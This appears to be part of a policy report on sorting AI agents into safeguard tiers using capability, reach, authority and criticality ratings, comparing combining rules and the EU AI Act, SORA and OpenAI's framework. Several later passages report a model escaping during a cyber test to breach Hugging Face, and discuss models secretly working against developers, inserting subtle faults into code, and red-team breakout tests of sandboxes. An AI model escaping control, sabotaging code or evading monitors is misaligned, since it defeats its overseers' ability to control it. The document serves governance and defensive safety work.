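Khoo and colleagues mostly let the organisation that deploys an agent decide which systems count as critical. The organisation scores the impact of each risk from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic), considering the field, the purpose, the sensitivity of the data and whether a failure would affect government or critical infrastructure. In one example, an agent that builds web apps might delete database tables. They rate the impact 3 because the app runs only in a test area. Deleting a hospital's live records would presumably score higher. The framework doesn't list which systems are critical, so two organisations could rate the same system differently.

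Stein uses a more uniform method, based on O*NET, an American database of occupations that scores the impact of workers' decisions from 0 to 100. Tools that support occupations scoring below 50 count as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium and those above 75 as high. The method makes it practical to sort a very large number of tools, but it rates a kind of work rather than a particular system, so a file-editing tool gets the same score in a bakery as in a power station.

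People can also disagree about which band an action belongs in. Stein's examples of low-stakes actions include grading students in bulk, but Khoo and colleagues list education with medicine as a field where risks are more critical. Their view probably fits better when a grade decides whether a student gets a university place.

Government lists are a better starting point for the highest rating. Under the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities, for example, each member state identifies operators of essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. Being on such a list shouldn't be enough for the highest rating, because an electricity company also has minor systems, such as the one for its canteen menu. The rater should ask what would happen if the system in question stopped working, or gave wrong results, for a day. This question also helps with systems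 that a list may miss, such as free software that thousands of companies rely on.

The customer can rate the deployment first, but it has an interest in a low rating, so someone else should be able to check the rating. Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few language models, and suggests that they also monitor which agent tools these organisations use. A trial project with British financial authorities tracked tools that let agents make transactions.

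The list of systems an agent touches is harder to complete when the agent deals with other organisations' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation that controls all the agents can, at least in principle, list every system they touch, but one whose agents operate on the open internet may not know who runs the other agents. In that case, a cautious rater would consider the most critical system the agent could plausibly affect, as well as those it normally uses.

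| Criticality rating | What could follow if a system the agent touches fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or small losses that people can recover |
| 2 | Serious disruption or loss for one household or organisation |
| 3 | Serious disruption or loss across many organisations |
| 4 | Danger to life, or loss of an essential service such as power or water |

The criticality rating applies to the failure of one system or account, regardless of how many users the agent has. Otherwise, an agent with 50 million users would get a high rating for both reach and criticality because of its user count alone.

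### What the EU Code of Practice counts

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes factors that correspond to all three measures. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists potential sources of systemic risk, including the numbers of business users and end users. These counts cover people who use the model through another system, whom an API count tends to miss. The chapter also lists "scalability", such as running work in parallel, so counting users is not enough.

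For authority, the list includes access to tools and the level of human oversight. It also includes access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, and the vulnerability of the surroundings a model might affect, both of which are close to criticality. The chapter separately treats the abilities to use tools and to work autonomously as capabilities, which is much the same as distinguishing capability from authority.

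However, the list, which companies use to identify risks, has no scale or thresholds. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models, whereas growing with reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15. A model with modest capabilities and 50 million users might therefore fall outside the chapter, although the AI Act has a separate presumption based on 10,000 business users.

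For models that the chapter does cover, a company can run additional, lighter tests when user access changes or the model gets more tools, then use the results to decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. The chapter also says that companies should consider how adoption is growing when they identify risks, which could help them prepare before a model reaches millions of users.

### Breadth ratings for the four agents

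Agent A, the flaw finder, rates 1 for reach because, in this example, it has 400 users and fewer than 1,000 running copies. It rates 2 for authority because it may attack only isolated copies of software, which its users can reset, and it reports what it finds without touching live systems. It rates 3 for criticality because many organisations depend on the software it examines. If a customer connected A to the control system of a power station, criticality would rise to 4. A's capability rating already accounts for what a thief could do with it outside these limits.

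Agent B, the email and shopping assistant, rates 4 for reach, since its 50 million users are well above the 10 million line. It rates 2 for authority if it sends only routine messages and has a fixed limit of, say, $50 per purchase. Raising the limit to $5,000 would raise its authority rating to 3. One faulty order or lost message is usually just a nuisance, so it rates 1 for criticality. This assumes the developer keeps B away from password-reset emails, which could give it access to a user's bank account.

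Agent C rates 1 for reach because it has 60 users and few copies. It has the highest authority rating, 4, because it changes settings on live equipment without approval, and changing a setting again can't repair damage it has already done. Its criticality is also 4 because a failure could cut off the power. If C only suggested changes and engineers made them, its authority would fall to 1, but its criticality would stay at 4.

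Agent D's ratings are the least clear-cut. It gets 1 for reach because it has 1,000 copies, and one more would raise the rating to 2. If each copy were as busy as the agents at Anthropic, D would make over a million decisions a day, so a scale based on actions might well rate it higher. D gets 3 for authority because it runs code and changes shared research files without approval, but can't release products or change its own permissions. Its criticality is 2 because a failure would disrupt research at one company, but that rating holds only if D's network is properly isolated. The agent that reached Hugging Face was also taking part in an internal evaluation, so a rater should ask for evidence of the isolation and rate criticality as 3 if the developer can't provide it.

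## Combining the ratings into a tier

Each of the four invented agents now has four ratings, which must be combined into a single tier. The rule for combining them can matter as much as the ratings themselves. For example, Agent C, which adjusts equipment at electricity companies, ranks first under one simple rule and last under another.

| Combining rule | Agent A (flaw finder) | Agent B (email and shopping) | Agent C (electricity equipment) | Agent D (internal research) |
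|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are capability and reach both 3 or more? | No | No | No | No |
| Highest rating | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Number of ratings at 3 or more | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability times reach | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of all four ratings | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Capability, then highest breadth rating | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

### Requiring both capability and reach

The least demanding rule applies stronger safeguards only when capability and reach are both high. It affects few agents, and those it does affect are an obvious concern. But it covers none of the four agents, because A and D have too few users or copies, and B and C aren't capable enough.

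The rule is flawed because harm doesn't always require both high capability and wide reach. A is dangerous with few users, and B can do widespread harm with modest capability. On the invented reach scale, a developer could also give an agent with the highest capability rating to a million people before the rule required anything.

The EU AI Act contains traces of this rule alongside a looser one. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Its definition requires both "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a significant effect on the EU market, through either reach or actual or foreseeable harm. On that wording, reach without capability isn't enough. Under Recital 111, however, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant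 market impact due to its reach.

The operative text is the EU AI Act's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), which is Article 51. It offers two routes:

- A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.
- The European Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

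The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. Recital 111 gives examples such as the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, autonomy, scalability and access to tools. Reach can therefore support a designation, but the Commission weighs it with the other criteria.

The models behind Agents A and D would probably qualify through their training compute. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so D's model might not qualify until its developer sold it. B's model would need a designation. Its tools, autonomy and 50 million users would support one, but a developer could object that the definition still requires high-impact capabilities. C's 60 users would add almost nothing to the case for designating its model. The Act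 deals with AI in critical infrastructure mainly through separate rules for high-risk systems.

This discretion helps with unusual cases that a formula would get wrong, but it is less useful as a trigger because a developer can't work out in advance how many users would lead the Commission to act.

### Letting the highest rating decide

A much stricter rule puts an agent in the tier of its highest rating. All four agents have at least one rating of 4, so all four go in the top tier.

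Toh and Jain propose a rule of this kind for deciding who may use an AI system. They assign the system to one of three tiers on each of four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of its field of use, and an axis that combines declared purpose with demonstrated safety. The overall tier is

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S},

which is just the highest of the four. A developer can't lower the tier by describing the product modestly. A system that its developer offers for teaching still goes in Tier 3 if its capability calls for it. If testers show that someone could remove a system's safeguards, the system may also move up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence.

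Agents A and D would reach Tier 3 on capability, and C would because it controls critical infrastructure. B would probably reach it too, since Tier 3 includes systems offered for autonomous operation. But Tier 3 is open only to vetted organisations and purposes, so on a literal reading B would have to stop serving the general public. Its developer might avoid this by adding points where the user checks B's work, which would lower its autonomy level.

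The tier limits access, so the number of users isn't one of the axes used to set it. Toh and Jain write the limit as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is access, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). The permitted access B never rises as capability, autonomy or consequence increases, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. In their formula for risk, wider access adds risk by weakening control over the system. The formula doesn't include the risk from more users giving an agent more chances to make a mistake, which is the main worry with Agent B.

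The main strength of the highest-rating rule is that a low rating can't cancel out a high one. It is also easy to audit, because one well-supported 4 is enough to determine the tier.

But the highest-rating rule can fill the top tier quickly. Four ratings from 1 to 4 can combine in 256 ways, and 175 of those (68%) include at least one 4. Adding more ratings raises that share. The framework by Liu and colleagues scores agents on twelve dimensions with three levels each, including control over other agents and harm that accumulates across sessions. If every combination of those scores were equally common, the rule would put over 99% of agents in the top tier. Real agents won't be spread evenly across the combinations, but a designer who adds a dimension should still expect the top tier to grow.

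The rule also assumes that a 4 is equally serious on every scale. A 4 for criticality can mean deaths, while a 4 for reach may only mean that millions of people use an agent for something trivial. An agent with full control over an office coffee machine would also go in the top tier, because it would have a 4 for authority.

### Counting the high ratings

A third rule, which falls between the previous two, sets the tier by how many ratings are high. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counts how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence a system is strong in.

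| Tier | Condition | Example in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | – |
| 1 | Strong in one | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures (intelligence) |
| 2 | Strong in two | OpenAI's o3 (generality and intelligence) |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Artificial general intelligence |
| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | – |

The proposal would ban Tier 4 systems until countries agreed to lift the limit on computing power.

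The argument for counting is that the three qualities are much more dangerous together. The Future of Life Institute points out that a system with all three could replace people, make long-term plans and perhaps escape control, whereas AlphaFold is better than any human at one task but can't do anything else. This argument seems right for loss of control but works less well for misuse, since a narrow tool that designed dangerous viruses on request would be rated strong only in intelligence and go in Tier 1. National authorities would still audit its safety, but the requirements would be less demanding than those for a general chatbot like o3.

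None of the three qualities measures breadth of deployment. "Generality" is the range of things a system can do, which is part of capability. Agent B would get the same tier with 50 users as with 50 million, and Agent C would get the same tier if it adjusted coffee machines instead of electrical equipment.

Counting the four invented ratings instead would give agents A, C and D a score of 2 and B a score of 1. It would also treat a 3 and a 4 the same, so an agent with two 3s would outrank one with a single 4, even if that 4 meant it could break into well-protected systems unaided.

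### Multiplying the ratings

Multiplying capability by reach gives Agent B a score of 8, A and D a score of 4 and C a score of 2. C comes last because this rule leaves out its two 4s, for authority and criticality. Multiplying all four ratings reverses the order: C scores 32, A and D score 24 and B scores 16. All four scores are low on a scale that goes up to 256, because a single rating of 1 or 2 lowers the product so much.

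There is a good reason to multiply the ratings: expected harm is the number of uses times the chance of harm per use times the size of the harm. If B makes 50 million purchases a month, gets one in 10,000 wrong and loses $50 each time, it causes $250,000 of harm a month. Multiplying is the right calculation when the inputs are real quantities, the agent acts often enough for its error rate to be measured, and the losses are small enough that only the total matters.

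Ratings are different because they only put things in order. B has 125,000 times as many users as A, but its reach rating is only four times as high. This can make the product rank agents the wrong way round. Suppose a second scale rates expected loss per user, with 1 for up to $0.10 and 2 for up to $10:

| Agent | Users | Loss per user | Actual loss | Ratings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
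| First | 900,000 | $9 | $8.1 million | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Second | 11 million | $0.11 | $1.2 million | 4 and 2 | 8 |

The second agent gets twice the score but does about a seventh of the damage.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on risk assessment in computer security, shows the same problem using numbers typical of published standards. Its two basic requirements are that similar risks get the same score and that scenarios with the same score have similar risks. Multiplying rating classes breaks both, and two scenarios with the same score could differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reviews similar criticisms of the coloured grids that many companies use to rank risks. It credits Anthony Cox and his colleagues with proving that such grids can do worse than ranking risks at random. Some grids may still be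 useful, but this is a strong reason to test a combining rule on realistic cases before relying on it.

*Recursive Governance* offers a more careful version for agents. It multiplies impact (up to 10) by autonomy (up to 5), then adds a separate score T for the tools an agent can use, which can't exceed 20:

R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × T.

The highest possible score is 38. An agent that scores 28.5 or more goes in Tier 1, the strictest tier here, and an agent that scores below 15.2 goes in Tier 3. The limit on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. For example, a read-only agent with 60 tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. Simply multiplying impact by autonomy and adding the tool score would have given it 32.

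Agent C would probably get the maximum for impact and autonomy, so it would score at least 30 and go in Tier 1. But if the operators added an approval step that cut its autonomy to 1, it could score at most 6 + 8 = 14, and would drop straight to the least strict tier even though it still worked on the electricity supply. The lower tier is reasonable only if the engineers read what they approve.

### Rare disasters

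Expected harm can be misleading even when all the numbers are real. Agent B causes $250,000 of harm a month, or $3 million a year. Suppose Agent C has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $3 billion. Its expected harm is also $3 million a year, so a rule based on expected harm would treat the two agents alike.

One reason to treat B and C differently is that nobody knows C's expected harm very well. B's developer can learn its error rate within weeks by counting refunds. If C's true annual chance of causing a blackout were 1 in 100, its expected harm would be $30 million a year, but there would still be a 90% chance of no blackout in the first ten years. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no blackout in that time would be 99%. Ten years without a blackout would therefore be very weak evidence about which estimate is right.

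The losses also differ in whether they can be compensated. B's developer can budget for $3 million of refunds a year, and its customers get their money back. A small software company could not pay for a $3 billion blackout, and no payment could make up for any deaths the blackout might cause.

Expected harm also doesn't reflect whether failures happen together. A thousand separate errors over a year and a thousand errors in one minute can have the same expected harm, but the second case could overwhelm the people who have to fix them. This matters for B as well, because its copies may share a model and receive the same faulty update. Similarly, European guidance on flying many drones at once, as in a light show, recommends examining failures that could affect all of them.

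For agents that could cause a disaster, it is simpler to set the tier by the possible damage and leave the probability out of the rule. Expected harm could still be used with a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a blackout and a heavier weight on deaths. I expect those changes would help, but the tier would then depend mostly on two numbers that are very hard to check.

### Averaging the ratings

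Averaging the ratings hides the extremes that matter most. Each of the four agents has a 4, but their averages all fall between 2.25 and 2.75, so a trigger that required an average of 3 would catch none of them. An agent with one 4 and three 1s has a lower average (1.75) than an agent with four 2s.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar objection to tests of general intelligence in AI. A system that scores 90% for processing speed and 0% for storing long-term memories still earns 9 points out of 100 from the two together, although it can't retain anything it learns. He argues that equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that every ability matters equally.

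Unequal weights don't solve the problem for safeguards. If reach counts double, Agent B moves from last place to first, with an average of 2.6. If capability counts double instead, Agents A and D tie for first with 2.8 and B is last again. Reynolds suggests publishing the equal-weight score next to the weighted one and showing how the result changes with the weights, but a trigger still has to produce one answer.

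### Using a grid

A grid gives each combination of two ratings its own cell, so the designer can decide what each combination requires without doing arithmetic on the ratings. With four ratings, the simplest grid puts capability on one axis and the highest of the three breadth ratings on the other.

The grid reduces three breadth ratings to one, which hides where an agent's breadth rating came from. Agents B and C share a cell, with 2 for capability and 4 for breadth. B's 4 comes from its 50 million users, so it needs spending limits and a way to spot errors that affect many people at once. C's 4 comes from its control over live equipment, so it needs something closer to an engineer's approval and a physical cut-off. Agents A and D also share a cell, although A's breadth rating of 3 comes from criticality and D's comes from authority.

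Drone regulators have a more careful design, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which covers flights that are too risky for the lightest rules but may not need full aircraft certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

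SORA starts with the danger to people on the ground. Part of its grid looks like this:

| People per square kilometre | Drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

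A small drone over a dense city gets a 6, the same as a 20-metre drone over small farms. The rules for choosing the inputs are cautious. A small but very fast drone goes in the column for its speed, not its size, and the operator must use the population density of the most crowded part of the area at risk.

Each row has roughly ten times as many people as the one above and adds one point. Adding points on a scale of tenfold steps is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so the grid is a form of multiplication. The invented ratings can't work this way because the upper limit for reach rises a hundredfold from 1 to 2 but only tenfold from 2 to 3, and nobody has worked out how many times more dangerous an authority rating of 4 is than a 3.

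SORA then rates the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft from a to d and combines it with the ground risk, after allowing for protective measures. The result is one of six levels. In effect, each kind of risk calls for a level of its own:

| SORA level | Final ground risk that calls for it | Air risk that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or less | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
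| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

The flight gets the higher of the two levels, so a ground risk of 3 with an air risk of c leads to level IV. SORA in effect multiplies factors that contribute to the same harm, such as the number of people below and the size of the drone. It takes the higher level when the harms are different, because empty airspace doesn't make a drone safer for the crowd underneath it. If the final ground risk is above 7, the flight falls outside SORA and must meet the stricter rules for certified aircraft.

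AI regulators could borrow this structure, but not its precision. SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and EASA notes that authorities are very unlikely to miss a death. SORA leaves out damage to critical infrastructure, the harm that makes Agent C dangerous, because such damage is hard to quantify and countries view it differently.

### A rule for the four agents

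SORA's structure suggests treating an agent's different routes to serious harm separately, then letting the worst one decide. A simple version for the invented scales would use three routes:

- A very capable agent can do great damage if someone misuses it or it escapes control, even with few users. Capability therefore counts in full.
- A single action can do great damage only if the agent has the authority to take it and the system is critical. This route uses the lower of the two ratings.
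- Small errors can add up across many users. Reach counts, but only up to 3, because the Joint Research Centre study found that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

Written as a formula, the rule is

tier = max{capability, min(authority, criticality), min(reach, 3)}.

| Agent | Capability | Lower of authority and criticality | Reach, up to 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
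| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The coffee-machine agent would no longer reach the top tier, because its criticality is only 1. Of the 256 possible combinations of ratings, 76 would fall in the top tier, down from 175. Three of the four agents would remain there, but they were chosen as hard cases.

The rule is invented and untested. Its most obvious weakness is how it rates an agent that only advises engineers at a power station. The agent's authority is 1, so the second route gives it a 1, even if the engineers follow its advice without thinking. The limit on reach is also open to challenge, since the study behind it dealt mainly with biased answers rather than actions. An attacker who took control of 50 million inboxes at once might cause far more harm than the kind covered in the study.

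### One tier or four ratings

A single tier is easy to understand and enforce. A customer can ask which tier an agent is in, and an inspector can check the agent against one list of safeguards. The tier also shows a regulator which agents to look at first. Four separate ratings don't show whether an agent rated 4, 1, 2 and 3 deserves attention before one rated 2, 1, 4 and 4.

But a single tier can also remove a developer's reason to be careful. Agent A is already in Tier 4 because of its capability. If its developer let it change live systems, its authority rating would rise from 2 to 4, but its tier would stay the same and the rule would require no new safeguards. Keeping the four ratings as a profile would show the change.

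*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile for banks and similar firms. The profile gives each deployment one of five autonomy tiers, from T0 to T4, and lists other features next to the tier. It is meant to help two institutions with the same deployment describe it the same way. A vendor's own claims aren't enough to set the tier. If there isn't enough evidence for any reliability claim, the deployment gets a U, for "unprofiled", and the firm must fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

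An agent's tier alone is also not a reliable measure of its safety. Under the proposal, a T4 agent must put itself into a safe state when it can't continue, while a T3 agent relies on a person to take over. If the safe state works and the person isn't paying attention, the T4 agent may be safer.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy its organisation allows. The capability level sets an upper limit on autonomy, and the organisation can choose a lower level. For example, the operators of a system that finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling operations run it one level below the limit. In this framework, greater capability makes more autonomy acceptable, whereas in Toh and Jain's model it leads to tighter access. Both approaches can be sensible because capability affects accidents and misuse differently, but a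 single tier would hide the conflict between them.

Profiles are harder to enforce because an inspector has to check four ratings instead of one, and a developer can dispute each of them. Writing a separate list of safeguards for each of the 256 combinations would be impractical, so each rating would need its own requirements. The number of combinations grows with the number of ratings, and the twelve dimensions used by Liu and colleagues allow 531,441.

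It is probably best to use both a tier and a profile. The tier would determine how much proof and outside scrutiny an agent needs, and the profile would determine which safeguards it gets. SORA does something similar. Its six levels determine how strictly an operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, but a separate rating covers how well the drone must stay inside its permitted area. That second rating can fall as the level rises, because a more reliable drone is less likely to fly away, so one overall number could not express both.

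In SORA, JARUS also rates each protective measure on how much it reduces risk and on how certain that reduction is, and counts only the lower rating. A measure with a medium effect but low assurance therefore counts as low. The same rule could apply to an agent's profile. If Agent C's operator claimed that engineers approved every change but could not show that they did, C's authority rating would stay at 4.

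A high tier shouldn't by itself mean shutting an agent down, because then the most important agents could never run. *Recursive Governance* quarantines a top-tier agent only when failures spread to it from systems it depends on.

Agent C's entry in a register might read "Tier 4: capability 2, reach 1, authority 4, criticality 4". Checking all four ratings is worth the effort for agents in Tiers 3 and 4. For an agent in Tier 1 or 2, an inspector could usually check just the tier and examine all four ratings only if something changed.

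## Choosing safeguards for each tier

Agents A, C and D are all in Tier 4, but a safeguard that suits one can be useless for another. Having an engineer approve changes to electrical equipment makes Agent C safer, but it can't stop a thief from copying the model behind Agent A. The tier can set how much evidence there must be that an agent's safeguards work, and the four ratings can determine which safeguards it gets.

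The amount of proof required could rise with each tier. In Tier 1 the developer would complete a short check, and in Tier 2 it would keep its own test results on file. In Tier 3 it would send those results to an outside reviewer, and in Tier 4 outside testers would try to defeat the safeguards before the agent starts work.

A recent OpenAI agreement gives some idea of what Tier 4 testing could involve. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

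### Safeguards by rating

Some entries in the table below, such as weight protection and gradual rollout, come from industry practice. This design adds short-lived credentials, reversible actions and manual fallback, as well as the ratings at which each safeguard starts to apply.

| Rating | What could go wrong | Required at 3 | Added at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Someone misuses or steals the model, or the agent escapes control | Protection of model weights, training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse | Isolation and full monitoring during development, even if nobody plans a release |
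| Reach | One fault affects many people at once | Gradual rollout, an easy way for users to report incidents | Quick return to the previous version, rehearsed in advance |
| Authority | The agent does harm before anyone notices | Credentials that expire within hours, reversible actions wherever possible | A person's approval for any action that nobody can undo |
| Criticality | An important system fails | Independent testing on a copy of the system | Staff who can run the system by hand and regularly practise doing so |

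Protecting the weights comes first for capable models because someone who steals them can remove other safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful training examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

An attacker may not need the weights. In "distillation", someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs, and the copy can learn the skills without the refusals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests in which attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against the first version of GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a copy can still learn from the answers that ordinary users see.

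Gradual rollout works much better for Agent B than for Agent A. Suppose an update makes an agent do something wrong for 1 in 10,000 users. If B's developer gives the update to 1% of users first, about 50 of those 500,000 people will run into the fault. That should be enough to reveal it before it reaches the other 49.5 million, provided that people report it. There is only a 4% chance that any of A's 400 users would run into the same fault, so A's developer has to find it through testing.

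Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief or a misdirected agent can do damage, but even a credential that lasts two hours leaves enough time to delete a database. Making actions reversible helps. For example, an agent might move files to an archive that it has no permission to empty.

Approval steps create a loophole. If C made only small, reversible changes by itself and engineers approved the rest, its authority rating could fall from 4 to 2, which would also lower its tier from 4 to 2. But an authority rating of 2 doesn't require approval, so the operator could then remove the step that lowered the rating. To prevent this, the operator should have to keep the approval step for as long as it relies on that rating.

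The four agents would get quite different safeguards:

| Agent | Ratings of 3 or more | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Capability 4, criticality 3 | Encrypted weights, refusal to attack live systems, full monitoring, and outside tests of whether A can leave the isolated software copies it works on |
| B | Reach 4 | Updates for 1% of users first, a button for reporting a wrong purchase or message, and a return to the previous version within an hour |
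| C | Authority 4, criticality 4 | An engineer's approval for large changes, credentials that expire within hours, tests on a simulated electricity network, and staff who can take over |
| D | Capability 4, authority 3 | Encrypted weights, no internet access, full monitoring from the start of development, short-lived credentials, and a way to undo changes to shared files |

B's developer can skip special protection for the model's weights, because someone who stole the weights behind an ordinary email assistant would gain few dangerous abilities. The developer would lose that exemption if it moved B to a more capable model.

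### OpenAI's claims about its safeguards

The Preparedness Framework is probably the fullest published example of matching safeguards to a rating, although it rates only capability. For each deployment, OpenAI lists the plausible ways severe harm could happen and chooses safeguards against each one. It also decides how to measure whether each safeguard works and what standard the safeguard must meet.

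The safeguards have to support at least one claim for every plausible route to severe harm. Three possible claims concern malicious users, and five concern a "misaligned" model that causes the harm by itself.

| Danger | Claim | Example of a safeguard | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | Robustness: users can't get dangerous help | Training the model to refuse | Experts try to get around the refusals |
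| Malicious users | Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops misuse before the harm grows too large | Automated detection followed by human review | Time taken to fix a newly discovered weakness |
| Malicious users | Trust-based access: the people with access won't cause the harm | Identity checks and gradual release | Watching for abuse as more people get access |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability: the model can't do the harm alone | None, since this claim rests on capability tests | Tests of long tasks without human direction |
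| Misaligned model | Value alignment: the model avoids harm in unfamiliar situations | Methods that control deceptive behaviour | Testers build situations that might tempt the model to deceive |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment: the model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Training on a detailed set of rules | Large-scale tests in realistic settings |
| Misaligned model | System oversight: people or other models catch harmful actions | Compulsory human approval, logs that nobody can edit | Testers train an agent to misbehave and see whether monitors catch it |
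| Misaligned model | System architecture: the model lacks the access it would need | Limits on credentials, tools and internet use | The model tries to break weaker versions of the controls |

Two of these claims depend on breadth of deployment. Trust-based access limits who can use an agent, and system architecture limits what the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI can therefore treat a narrow deployment as a safeguard. This suits Agent A, because its developer can vet 40 organisations thoroughly. But an attacker could steal a vetted customer's password, so Agent A still needs monitoring.

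### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's framework mostly leaves staff to judge whether a wider deployment needs more protection, but its requirements for High cyber capability include one explicit condition about breadth of deployment.

| Field in which a model is High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Before external deployment | Not listed |
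| Cybersecurity | Required | For external deployment | For "large-scale internal deployment" |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

The framework separately calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for models that can carry out long tasks without direction and are High or Critical in any field. So the empty cells don't mean such models get no protection.

OpenAI never defines "large-scale", so it is unclear whether Agent D, with 1,000 copies running inside its developer, counts. Setting a minimum number of copies would make the condition clearer but would still exclude a single copy with an administrator's password, which could do more damage than 1,000 well-isolated ones. The condition would work better if it covered any internal agent with either many copies or high authority.

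It is also unclear whether a test counts as a deployment. This matters because the July break-in at Hugging Face started during a test of cyber skills. Axios reports that OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards then used on its released products would have prevented the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI apparently had suitable safeguards but did not use them in the test.

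An agent like D poses dangers besides escape. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two. An employee could misuse a version of the model without the usual refusals, or the model could put subtle faults into the code that researchers use. Isolation doesn't prevent faulty code, so D's developer would also need people or a separate model to check D's work.

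At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whatever it plans to release. This requirement works as a capability floor, a minimum set of safeguards that a very capable agent must have however narrowly people deploy it. The framework doesn't specify those safeguards, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them.

Astra was the first real test of this rule. During the August pause, OpenAI let some training and testing continue if they met the new security requirements. In the model's system card, a safety report published with a release, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring of everything the model does and an alignment test that can block internal use. These measures are substantial and fit the risks of a model like Astra. But without a published Critical standard, outsiders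 can't tell whether OpenAI met a standard it had already set or chose the measures as it went along.

### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its current practice on 18 November 2026. At each stage of a model's development and use, it judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access", and it changes the mix as access grows.

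| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, who train and test it in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) | Sandboxing and monitoring, with no live internet access |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | More reliance on alignment, controls on the surrounding system and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and system controls, with monitoring in most settings |

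During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model to behave as intended, so it tries to make bad behaviour harmless. It runs the model in virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It then tests whether these barriers still hold by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Employees need a model that can do real work, so its restrictions have to be a little looser. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家, staff can give a model access to more of the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then focuses on stopping the model from getting around restrictions, leaking data or sending sensitive information to the wrong place.

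This is closer to a combined trigger than the 2025 framework, because safeguards change when access changes, even if the model stays the same. However, the three stages don't separate agents by reach. Agents A and B would both count as external, although A has 400 users and B has 50 million. D could be in the first or second stage, depending on whether it stays in a sandbox or works with the company's live systems.

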